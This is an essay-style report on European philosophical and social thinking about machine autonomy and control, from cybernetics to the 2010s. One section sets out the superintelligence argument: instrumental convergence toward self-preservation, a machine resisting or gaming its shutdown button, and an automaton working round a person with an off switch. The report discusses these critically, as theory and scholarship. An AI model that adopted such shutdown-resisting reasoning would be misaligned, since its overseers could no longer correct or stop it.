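# German, French and Nordic thinking on machine autonomy and control, from cybernetics to the 2010s

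## Background: cybernetics, machine autonomy and superintelligence

People in the German-speaking countries, France and the Nordic countries have argued about machines that make decisions, and about who controls them, since 1948. That year the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, in which he named a new field, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and by extension in societies. Over the next seventy years philosophers, engineers, sociologists, trade unions, parliamentary advisers and ethics councils took up the subject. Most of them wrote before 2012, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, took off. Most also had no contact with the English-language writers who, from about 2000, warned of superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

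### Feedback and purpose

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which a household thermostat illustrates. Someone sets a temperature, an instrument measures the actual temperature of the room, and the difference between the two controls the furnace. If the room is too cold, more oil flows to the furnace; if it is too warm, the flow slackens or stops. The instrument then measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call such feedback negative because the correction opposes the error. Once the temperature is set, the system needs no operator, and Wiener chose the thermostat as a case in which "no human element intervenes".

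In the simplest, linear machines, let X be the setting, A the factor by which the motor turns its input into output, and λ the factor that multiplies the output before it is subtracted from the setting. The motor's input is then Y = X − λAY, so Y = X/(1 + λA), and the output is AX/(1 + λA). If λA equals 9, a small percentage change in A changes the output by only a tenth of that percentage. Engineers like feedback because a worn motor or a heavy load then barely affects the result. But the loop can also become unstable. If the correction arrives late and is larger than the error, each swing exceeds the one before. A badly designed thermostat can make a house swing violently between hot and cold.

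Wiener came to the subject through gunnery during the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell reached it. The pilot could swerve, but only in ways that the aircraft, the human body and his training allowed. Since a human pilot flew the target and a human gunner usually pointed the gun, Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe people and machinery in the same terms. They guessed that voluntary movement also works by feedback. A person reaching for a pencil guides the hand by the distance left to cover, rather than by commanding particular muscles. If so, some illness should make the hand overshoot and swing back and forth like a faulty steering engine. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who said at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, which often accompanies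 injury to the cerebellum.

Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the gun predictor "was not a success". The physiology went better. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth used the servo engineers' methods to calculate how fast a cat's leg muscle should oscillate under load. They got about 13.9 beats per second; the observed rate ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent but held the work back for further confirmation, which seems right because they had tested only one muscle in one species.

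In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) rejected the view that every machine has a purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement tends towards no final state, and a gun can be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo, however, uses signals from the target to correct its course until it arrives, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". They then narrowed the old philosophical word "teleological", which had suggested that a future goal causes present events, to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This definition does not require the future to affect the present, and it applies to cats as well as torpedoes.

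Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they conceded that this definition was vague. It also covered only outward behaviour, not inner structure, so a torpedo could satisfy it without wanting anything or choosing its target. Still, by 1948 a serious scientist could speak of a machine's purpose and mean a property that engineers could build into it.

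Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* at the request of the Paris publisher Hermann et Cie. He met M. Freymann of the firm in 1947, on a trip to a mathematics conference in Nancy.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Most disagreements about machines and control turn on which of two claims a writer has in mind.

Machine autonomy is a particular machine's capacity to choose its actions without human direction at each step, and it comes in degrees. Wiener described a railway signal tower in which a signalman pulls the levers and an indicator shows him whether each switch has actually moved. He is not entirely free, because a locking mechanism prevents the more disastrous combinations of levers. A thermostat operates without a person, and a torpedo steers itself to a target. Examining any of these devices is enough to determine how autonomous it is.

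The autonomy of technology is the much larger claim that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, whatever people want. This can be true even if no single machine is autonomous. No car of the 1950s drove itself, yet a critic could argue that cars were remaking towns in a way that no voter or mayor had chosen and none could stop. The evidence has to come from history, from whether societies have refused or redirected technologies available to them, because inspecting a machine cannot test the claim.

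Both ideas appear in *Cybernetics*. Wiener foresaw automatic factories with computing machines as their nervous systems, and thought they made the dominance of machines, until then a fancy of the novelist Samuel Butler, an immediate problem. On the next page he wrote that "we do not even have the choice of suppressing" the new techniques, because if scruple held the better engineers back, the work would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal". This argument concerns competition among people rather than the intelligence of machines, and would apply just as well to a new poison gas. Wiener took his warning to American trade-union officials, who listened sympathetically but could do little with it. The Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, who reviewed the book in *Le Monde* that December, raised the prospect of a machine that governs.

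People who confuse the two claims argue at cross purposes. An engineer may show that a robot only executes its program, but this doesn't settle whether a country could decide to do without robots. Likewise, a historian can show that no government could have halted automation without showing that any machine chooses its own actions. The two problems also need different remedies, since an off switch may deal with a wayward machine but doesn't help when an economy depends too heavily on its machines for anyone to switch them off.

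### The rationalist argument

The English-language writers on superintelligence were concerned with the extreme case of machine autonomy. This report calls their account the rationalist framing, after the online community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky. The account centres on one very capable agent with the wrong goals, and it has five steps.

1. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one again. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good was no opponent of the project: he thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He also attached a date, in a sentence that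 organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, and judged it "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. It did not. The failure of the date leaves the mechanism standing, though the mechanism has a condition of its own, that each improvement must not be too much harder to find than the last.

2. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and much depends on that choice. A critic may reply that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom's answer is that the critic may be right about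 rationality, but a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truth. He allowed small exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

3. Agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, building on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, and listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no ill will towards anybody. It could nevertheless use more computers, and people who might switch it off stand in its way. The thesis predicts the kind of thing such an agent would pursue and not its particular moves. It is also strongest for an agent without rivals; Bostrom conceded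 that competition among agents of similar power complicates the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

4. People do not know how to specify a goal that is safe to pursue without limit. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells Bostrom's example of a superintelligence with the task of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. The obvious repair is to ask for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown. But the machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting, and to build ever more equipment for the purpose. A shutdown button brings its own trouble. If the machine assigns too low a value to being off, it will resist; if too high, it will provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If its designers try to make it indifferent, it has reason to gamble,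 forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

5. Even a small chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth a great deal. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and the stakes include everyone who might have lived later. In a passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes in order to dispute, Bostrom put the expected loss, on conservative assumptions, above the value of 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>. The product is 10<sup>8</sup>, so a reduction in risk too small for anyone to notice would be worth a hundred million lives.

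The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the last step, which turns a speculation into a priority, on its own terms. He argues, as Harris condenses it in *Summary*, that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. Suppose that humanity faces a one-in-five chance of destruction in every century. Averting the disaster this century then gains, on average, only five centuries of history, because another disaster soon follows. If the chance is one in a thousand, the gain is a thousand centuries. The astronomical figure therefore depends on the future being safe once the present danger has passed, which people who think the danger is high have to argue for separately.

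An earlier step in the argument is weaker. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so a warning also requires the claim that somebody is likely to build a dangerous one. Bostrom offered a claim of this kind when he argued that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is probably easier to make than one that cares about human welfare. That is a judgement about engineering, and analysing the word "intelligence" cannot settle it. Burden questions another assumption, that a superintelligence would act to maximise some fixed measure of value. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that. If advanced machines do not either, the inference from a trivial goal to unlimited acquisition is much weaker.

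The ideas behind the argument are older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 of possible human extinction. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a benevolent superintelligence himself. His early work *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a design study for such a mind. By the time of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

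Bostrom, who is Swedish by birth, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that artificial intelligence was not a core part of its academic research in the early years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that brought the argument to a wide public. The institute's circle overlapped with Yudkowsky's. He spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and LessWrong, the forum where much of the rationalist discussion took place, grew out of the institute's group blog.

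### Places, dates and kinds of evidence

Most of the continental debate, which ran from Wiener's book to about 2018, had thus taken place before *Superintelligence* appeared. For much of that time, a machine that decides meant a feedback controller, an industrial robot or an expert system, a program that applied rules elicited from human specialists. Somebody had written the rules, so one could at least ask who. Learning machines also existed, and in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* Wiener reported that a checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Well before 2012, learning systems were doing everyday work such as reading cheques and filtering spam. The change around that year was in scale, as faster hardware made large, many-layered neural networks practical. These were soon recognising images with high accuracy, playing video games and defeating a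 world champion at Go. Nobody writes the rules that such a network follows, so an older argument that treats a program as its author's instructions may still hold, but it needs new support.

The sources also differ in what they can establish. A valid philosophical argument shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. Theories about whole societies can't be tested by experiment, so they can only be judged by whether they fit the historical record better than rival theories do. A novel can show that a course of events is possible and how one step might lead to the next, but not that the events are likely. The same is true of the paperclip thought experiment. Workplace experiments provide firmer evidence, though what happened at one newspaper or shipyard may not happen at another. Expert assessments often contain forecasts, which can be proved right or wrong only if they include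 a date, as Good's did. A survey records how people answered the particular question they were asked. An ethics council's opinion may be well reasoned and still have no effect. A law is meant to have an effect, so one has to find out whether people obey it.

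## Can a machine have purposes of its own?

In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that scientists might always study machines and organisms by the same methods, unless one group had some unique characteristic that the other lacked. They added that no such characteristic had appeared so far, which left critics room to propose one. Over the next twenty years, five thinkers from Germany and France took up the issue. Hans Jonas and Raymond Ruyer each named something that machines lack. Gotthard Günther thought the choice between mind and thing too narrow. Karl Steinbuch built a learning circuit and saw no limit in principle to what automata could do. Gilbert Simondon considered the self-sufficient machine a poor ideal.

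### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas, a philosopher who had left Germany in 1933, published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in 1953 and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. He accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, but nothing that happens to the torpedo, including a miss, matters to it.

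The 1943 paper supports this complaint more than its authors noticed. Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on "the awareness of 'voluntary activity'", but then defined purpose by outward behaviour alone, which left out the awareness.

Jonas asked what one would have to add to the torpedo to give it a purpose of its own. It already has something like a sense organ, which picks up signals from the target, and something like limbs, and feedback connects the two. A cat also has an appetite, and the mouse is a goal for the cat, rather than just a source of signals, only because of that appetite. A servomechanism could plot the same course to intercept the mouse, but the chase would matter only to the machine's owner.

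Jonas traced appetite to metabolism. An organism constantly loses matter and has to replace it, so it must keep acting to exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running. A navy can store a torpedo for ten years and then fire it, but a cat whose body stops working is dead. For Jonas, only a being that must keep acting to exist has anything at stake.

An obvious counterexample is a machine that has to feed itself. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots designed to head for a lighted hutch when their batteries ran low. Jonas could reply that a robot with a flat battery still exists and will run again once somebody charges it. That is a reasonable answer to the counterexample, but it doesn't explain why a precarious existence should bring feeling with it. Because bacteria also metabolise, Jonas accepted that even the simplest organisms have some degree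 of inwardness. He argued that we, as living bodies, can recognise concern in other living bodies. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that bacteria care about anything.

### Where information comes from

Ruyer approached the question through information, arguing in *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* (published in French in 1954) that machines transmit information but do not originate it. Gagnon's *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination* (2024) compares this claim to the impossibility of perpetual motion. An engine converts energy without creating any, and a telephone or computer likewise transmits what somebody has put into it. For Ruyer, the original source of information is always a consciousness.

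Information theory partly supports Ruyer's thesis. Let H be the average amount of information in a message, in bits. If a machine computes its output Y from its input X by a fixed rule, then H(Y) ≤ H(X), so the output never contains more information than the input. But this no longer holds if the machine includes a source of chance. Shuffling a pack of 52 cards yields about 226 bits, because the pack has 52! possible orders, but the result means nothing. Gagnon grants that shuffling produces information in this mathematical sense, which has little to do with the form or purpose that people find in things. Ruyer's thesis therefore has to be about meaning, and the theorem can't establish it.

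In his account, consciousness lets a person choosing a route see the possible paths together and pick one for the sake of something they value. An automaton merely settles into a path as its regulators reach balance, and at best it selects among possibilities that someone else has laid out. The distinction between selecting and inventing is hard to maintain. Every sonnet is one string of letters from a finite, though enormous, set, so a machine that could only select might still write one.

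Ruyer's forecasts have a mixed record. Woodward (2023), in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*, notes that Ruyer found it hard to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation or chess. He did better on cars, describing an automaton that would steer by radar or photoelectric cells. He doubted that the driver would ever have nothing to do but press a button for the maximum safe speed, though he allowed that engineers might come ever closer. Woodward, one of the book's translators, tests this doubt on a Tesla and finds that it holds up, but the test is easy because the car's Autopilot requires an attentive driver. A harder test would be the self-driving taxis of the company Cruise, which had nobody at the wheel. Woodward mentions that twenty of them gathered unprompted at a San Francisco intersection.

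Ruyer would have replied that people still decide what such cars' journeys are for, and people are pleased or annoyed with the results. He imagined people fearing a car that goes out by itself to discover which roads are scenic while its owner stays at home, and called these fears "entirely childish". In his terms, human beings always "frame" their machines. François Bonsack objected at the Royaumont symposium on information, whose proceedings were published in 1965, that this made human beings the only source of information. Gagnon partly agrees with Bonsack, because the world seems able to sustain order without us. Framing also has no bearing on control, since people can start a process for their own reasons and then find that they can't stop it.

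### Neither mind nor thing

Günther began from almost the same premise as Ruyer but reached the opposite conclusion. He was a German logician and Hegel scholar who followed his Jewish wife into exile and reached the United States in 1940. There he discovered science fiction, and in 1952 he wrote an afterword to the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"), as the afterword was titled, distinguishes two ideas of what a machine is. The first machine developed from the lever, imitates the human arm and performs work. The second would imitate the brain and supply information to steer the first.

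Günther gives the example of a driver in town. The highway code tells drivers to go when the light is green, but the junction is still full of cars, so this driver brakes. The driver produced that instruction, since no rule contained it. Günther thought that producing information presupposes consciousness, and that the calculating machines of 1952 only transformed what people fed into them. Ruyer would have agreed with all of this, but Günther went further. He concluded that whoever built a true second machine would have built some kind of consciousness, and he asked whether anyone could.

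He ruled out full self-consciousness in robots on logical grounds. An engineer has to describe a robot's brain in a language of a higher order than the one in which the robot thinks, but no language is of a higher order than one that contains "I", "you" and "self". If the robot could use those words with understanding, the engineer would have no language in which to design it. He left open the possibility of simple consciousness, without a sense of "I", and pointed to the experience of waking from chloroform, when the mind fills with contents before the self returns.

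The argument confuses making something with describing it. Parents produce children who speak the same language as they do, without first specifying them in a higher one. Günther himself gave a better counterexample in his 1955 essay "Seele und Maschine" ("Soul and Machine"), reprinted in *Homunkulus versus ROBOT* (2013). The mathematician John von Neumann had designed a machine that carries a coded description of itself, builds a copy from that description and then attaches a copy of the description to the new machine. If the description includes random elements, each generation can differ from the last. People would eventually face machines that they had not built, designed or specified in any language, and that they no longer fully understood.

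In the same essay, Günther attacks the belief that only minds act spontaneously. American engineers had fitted a convertible with a cell that raised the roof when it rained. That looks spontaneous but is predictable, because the same conditions always produce the same result. Günther borrowed a calculation from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to show how few switches a machine needs to avoid repeating itself. A mechanism with n two-way switches has 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of behaviour. Someone who changed pattern ten times a second for seventy years, without repeating one, would go through about 22 billion patterns, and 35 switches provide 34 billion. The calculation is right but proves less than Günther wanted, because a counter with 35 binary digits can also tick for seventy years without showing the same number twice, and nobody would call it spontaneous.

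In *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines", 1957, enlarged in 1963), Günther turned these thoughts into a programme for logic. Kronthaler (2014) explains that Günther tied the two values of classical logic, true and false, to a picture of the world in which everything is either object or subject. Information fits neither. Wiener had said that it is not matter or energy, and once it is in a machine it is not anybody's inner life either. Günther therefore counted three components: the object, the self-conscious subject, and between them the process of reflection, which a machine can carry out. Ordinary two-valued logic applies to any two of these but leaves out the third, so a full description needs all three pairs. His extra value does not lie between true and false, as those of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz do.

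A machine could then share in subjectivity without being a person. Engineers could transfer more and more of thinking into mechanisms without ever reaching a final limit, but no mechanism would ever quite become an "I". Mikhailovsky (2024), in *"Consciousness of Machines" (1957, 1963) by Gotthard Günter*, quotes Günther's view that nobody will ever decide whether humans are superior to a machine with a fully reflexive consciousness, because the question is wrongly put. Mikhailovsky sees the 1963 edition as a break with the pessimism about technology that had dominated West German philosophy.

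A new logic can allow for machine subjectivity, but it can't show that any machine has it. Ternes (2026) makes this point in *Noch einmal zu KI. Eine Marginalie zu Gotthard Günther* while disputing one of Günther's predictions. Günther expected that once thinking was spread across people and machines, the divide between one human being and another would become insignificant compared with the divide between humans and machines. Ternes finds no sign of this. Technical systems refer back to their earlier states and find solutions by themselves, but in Ternes's view that distributes reflection and not subjectivity, which depends on dealings between an "I" and a "you". This distinction seems right to me, since everything Günther demonstrated concerned processing.

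### A circuit that learned

Steinbuch, an engineer, ran development at the computer firm SEL in Stuttgart, where he coined the German word *Informatik* while automating order processing for the mail-order house Quelle. He took a chair at Karlsruhe in 1958. In his bestseller *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man", 1961), he argued that all we observe of mental functions is the intake, processing, storage and output of information, and that nobody had shown that explaining them requires anything beyond physics. If so, automata face no limit in principle. This conclusion follows if the observable functions are all there is to explain, but Jonas denied that they are.

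Steinbuch's practical problem was programming. Aumann (2007) recounts in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie* that programmers could already write routines for arithmetic but lacked even a working hypothesis for tasks such as translation. Steinbuch wanted automata that would find the necessary steps themselves. His first attempt was the Lernmatrix, or learning matrix, which he published in 1961. It imitates Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that hears a bell whenever food arrives comes to salivate at the bell alone.

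The matrix is a grid of wires. Here, each row stands for a property of a sign and each column for a meaning. Every crossing has a component whose conductance can change. In the learning phase, the operator switches on a sign's properties together with its correct meaning, and the crossings where both wires are live become conductive. In the second phase, which Steinbuch called the *Kannphase* ("can phase"), the operator switches on only the properties, and the column that collects the most current gives the meaning.

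Suppose a simplified matrix has to tell apart an L, a T and a squared-off C by four strokes. Each stroke has two rows, one live when the stroke is present and one live when it is absent. Without the second row, an L would excite the C column as strongly as its own, because a C contains every stroke of an L. After the operator has shown each letter once, the crossings hold these values:

| Row | L | T | C |
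|---|---|---|---|
| Left upright present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left upright absent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top bar present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top bar absent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom bar present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom bar absent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle upright present | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle upright absent | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In recall, the sum for column j is s<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>ij</sub> is the value at the crossing of row i and column j, and x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if row i is live and 0 if not. A clean L gives 4 in the L column, 0 in the T column and 3 in the C column, so L wins. If a smudge removes the stem of a T and leaves only the top bar, the sums are 1, 3 and 2, and T still wins. The matrix also works backwards, so switching on the T column brings up the properties of a T.

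Now the operator shows it a capital I with bars at top and bottom, which it has never learned. The columns again collect 1, 3 and 2, and the result is T. The circuit cannot register a new letter because the operator gave it only three columns.

Steinbuch showed that an inorganic circuit can learn a function from examples, without anyone writing a rule, and apply it to damaged signs. This seriously weakened the idea that a machine only carries out its author's instructions. But the operator still chose the letters, the properties and the meanings. Steinbuch expected later automata to improve their programs by a kind of mutation and selective breeding, and to develop forms of function that their designer had never thought of. The matrix did not demonstrate this. Even a machine that did it would need a standard for deciding which variants survive, and if the designer set that standard, the machine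 would still be serving the designer's purpose, though in new ways.

### The open machine

Simondon thought greater independence was the wrong goal for machines. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he ranked automatism as a rather low degree of technical perfection. To make a machine fully automatic, its designer has to fix its operation in advance and give up many other possible uses. A press that stamps out one part all day needs no operator, but it is useless once the factory needs a different part.

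Simondon thought the better machine was "open". Its designer leaves a margin of indeterminacy, a range within which outside signals can alter what it does. The governor on a steam engine is a simple example, since its valve position depends on the load at that moment. Open machines can respond to one another, and people work among them as interpreters. Simondon compared this role to an orchestral conductor's, who hurries or restrains the players as they do the same to him.

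Simondon considered the robot a myth, no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He noticed that people treat machines as mere lumps of useful matter but also imagine them as robots with hostile intentions, and he blamed both of these incompatible attitudes on a culture that doesn't understand how machines work. Monoskop's *Raymond Ruyer* lists Simondon among the philosophers whom Ruyer strongly influenced. Both men kept a human being in the circuit, but Ruyer put the person at the beginning and the end, as the source of the purpose and the judge of the result, whereas Simondon put the person in the middle, among the machines.

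Later technology has made Simondon's ranking of open machines above automatic ones harder to defend. Yuk Hui argues in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) that machines which feed their results back into their own operation have weakened the old opposition between mechanism and organism. They also weaken the opposition between open and automatic machines. In the factories of the 1950s, machines that ran more independently were usually less flexible, but a learning system can adjust to its surroundings and also run for long periods without a human interpreter. Simondon's advice to keep people among the machines may still be wise, but it can no longer rest on the claim that machines work better that way.

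### Danger without feeling

A torpedo can sink a ship whether or not the hit matters to it. More elaborate conduct doesn't require feeling either; a chess program protects its king without fearing for it. In a 1959 lecture, as Aumann reports, Steinbuch described an automaton with an internal model of the outside world. It would try out possible actions on the model, predict the reactions, and carry out only an action that led to the desired one. Steinbuch thought the computer memories of his day were too small to model anything but simple surroundings, but he expected that to change. With a good enough model, such a machine will find ways round obstacles, which may include a person with an off switch. The orthogonality thesis relies on the same minimal notion of a goal, a state towards which a system steers as circumstances change.

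So a machine can be dangerous without felt purposes, and Jonas's critique does not show that machines are safe. He did not claim that it did. He was disputing a theory of life and mind, and his later ethics of responsibility was about human power.

A defender of Jonas can still ask how anyone knows what a machine's goal is. In 1943 German submarines began to fire torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers, and Allied ships started towing noise-makers to draw them off. Before the decoys appeared, the torpedo's behaviour fitted "reach the ship" and "reach the loudest noise" equally well. When a torpedo blew up a noise-maker, the German navy counted it as a failure, but nothing had gone wrong for the torpedo. By contrast, snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake for a frog, because the frog stays hungry. If nothing matters to a machine, people who credit it with a final goal and use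 that goal to predict what it will do in new situations are going well beyond the behaviour they have seen.

Anyone who knows how the torpedo's microphones control its rudder can predict what it will do near a noise-maker, so an engineer can answer that nobody needs to settle what the torpedo really seeks. But that knowledge comes from examining the machine's insides, which the 1943 paper excluded, and it is much harder to get when the machine has learned its own connections.

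Jonas's emphasis on need also bears on how dangerous machines might be. An animal defends its life whatever else it is doing, but a machine without needs has a reason to keep running only as long as its task requires. A torpedo that misses its target, for example, simply runs out of power. The rationalist argument that machines will protect themselves therefore depends on their having tasks that are never quite finished.

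But Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one leaves out a case, which Günther's self-reproducing machines illustrate. If they copied themselves with random variations for a hundred generations, the variants that gathered metal and built copies fastest would become the most numerous. An observer would see them steering towards metal, even if nobody had wanted this and the machines felt nothing. In that case, they would be pursuing a goal that was neither their own, in Jonas's sense, nor anybody else's.

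## Social theories of technology out of control

A society can also end up serving a goal that nobody in it chose. From 1948 on, several French, German and Nordic writers argued that people could lose control of their affairs without any machine turning against them. They saw the danger in what governments, firms, experts and voters did with machines, or stopped doing because of them, so their arguments don't depend on whether a machine can want anything.

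### The governing machine

Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, nine weeks after the book. He was a theologian with a passion for logic, writing when hardly any computers existed and none in France, as Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*. The article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), lists devices that engineers had built or might soon build, including an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to run a postal cheque office and a chess machine that would beat the average human.

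Dubarle combined these into a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. The predictor proved that a machine could forecast what a person would probably do, and the chess player would show that a machine could find a good move. Politics, he thought, resembles the games von Neumann had analysed, but with many players and incomplete rules. A state with enough data on production, markets and average psychology could become the shrewdest player in every field and the only one to coordinate them all. (Wiener's English version has "best-informed player", but Dubarle's word, *avisé*, covers skill as well as data.) Just by playing well, "without outside violence", such a state could leave everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. Suppose a farmer holds back grain in the hope of a higher price. If the state has foreseen this, it releases its reserves, the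 price collapses, and the farmer goes bankrupt without any police involvement.

Dubarle gave no figures, but an invented example shows how little foresight the state would need to secure obedience. Suppose obeying the plan is worth 3 to a player, while deviating is worth 5 if the state fails to predict it and −10 if the state predicts it and has a countermove ready. If p is the probability of prediction, deviating is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p on average. That exceeds 3 only if p is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent, so obedience is the better choice even if the state foresees only one deviation in seven. With better prediction, the state can also make the plan worse for the player. At p = 1/2, deviating is worth −2.5 on average, so he will cooperate even if obeying is worth −2 and leaves him worse off.

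The example assumes a single player facing a state that can always inflict the loss. If thousands of farmers hold back grain together, the reserves may run out, and then the farmers succeed even though the state predicted their action.

Dubarle didn't expect the machine soon. Information would be hard to gather, but he thought the instability of predictions was a worse obstacle, because people change the rules of the game as they react to its results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. In the example, p falls once players work out how the state predicts them. Dubarle saw only two ways to keep predictions stable. Either most players stay unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps because some organised method paralyses their awareness, or they willingly leave the decisions to a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world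 state far worse than Hobbes's Leviathan.

Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He called it very penetrating but thought the machine "far too crude and imperfect" to take control by itself. In his view, the danger was that one person or group would use such machines to increase its control over everybody else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had designed them. He believed that something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where machine-like groups of men made policy with the help of game theory. He offered little evidence for this claim about the Soviet side.

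Wiener's reply fails as a correction of Dubarle, who never said that the machine would act alone. The player in Dubarle's game is the state, and skilled people exploit the rest. The two men actually disagreed about prediction. Wiener thought that a machine could dominate only a society whose members had become practically identical, and that the variety of human behaviour therefore protected us. With payoffs like those above, that protection is weak, because the state can be wrong six times out of seven and still win.

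Wiener also qualified his own reassurance a few pages later. A decision machine that can't learn follows its instructions exactly as worded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. One that can learn won't necessarily decide as its owners would have, or in a way they would accept. Wiener thought it reckless to hand responsibility to either kind of machine, or to armies and corporations that use people as cogs.

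By September 1950 Dubarle had retreated. That month the review *Esprit* printed four articles on thinking machines, and Johnson (2014), in *'French' Cybernetics*, counts them among the early attempts to explain the new science to French readers. The review's new editor, Albert Béguin, took up Dubarle's old alarm and denounced a race of technocrats who knew no law except measurable efficiency. In the same issue Dubarle wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was still time to think about it. Triclot describes this as a deliberate attempt to lower expectations after cybernetics had promised far too much. Dubarle was right about the timing, but that doesn't refute the argument about ruin and cooperation, and he did not say what was wrong with it.

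East Germany came closer to trying the idea. In 1952 its press introduced cybernetics as a "science" of obscurantists, in an article translated from Russian. Segal (2009), in *Programmer un pays*, recounts how the philosopher Georg Klaus persuaded the ruling party that the subject was compatible with Marxism. In the 1960s the state adopted it for economic planning and many other purposes. The country also had a closely policed population, which partly met Dubarle's first condition. But politicians continued to govern, and they decided whether to use cybernetics as a technique of control. It lost official favour after Erich Honecker replaced Walter Ulbricht as party leader in 1971.

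Meanwhile the amount of data kept growing. In *Le Monde* in October 1980, the former civil-service student Lucien Kalfon reported that the average French person appeared in two hundred files. He wrote that the old, cumbersome bureaucracy had often let people slip through gaps in the rules, and that computers were making this harder. In terms of the example, they were raising p. Kalfon was unsure whether such gaps counted as freedoms or only as comforts. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze took up the theme in his "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990), which describes a city where an electronic card opens each barrier, or on some days fails to, while a computer tracks everyone's position. He thought this kind of continuous adjustment was replacing the prisons, factories and schools that had disciplined people before.

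### Efficiency and self-augmentation

Jacques Ellul, who taught law and history at Bordeaux, thought that people would lose control even without a scheming state. His book *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954, in English *The Technological Society*) is about what he called technique, meaning all the methods, in any field, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. Assembly lines, advertising campaigns and filing systems are all techniques.

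Ellul's first mechanism is that people no longer really choose between two methods once they can measure one against the other. For example, a hospital manager may learn that a new timetable lets the same surgeons treat more patients. The manager can refuse it, but will then have to explain the longer waiting list, and will probably end up adopting it or being replaced by someone who will.

The second mechanism is self-augmentation. Technique grows through thousands of small improvements by people with no common plan, and each solution creates problems that require further techniques. Cars led to traffic lights, driving tests, compulsory insurance and breathalysers. Techniques from different fields also combine. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and advances geometrically.

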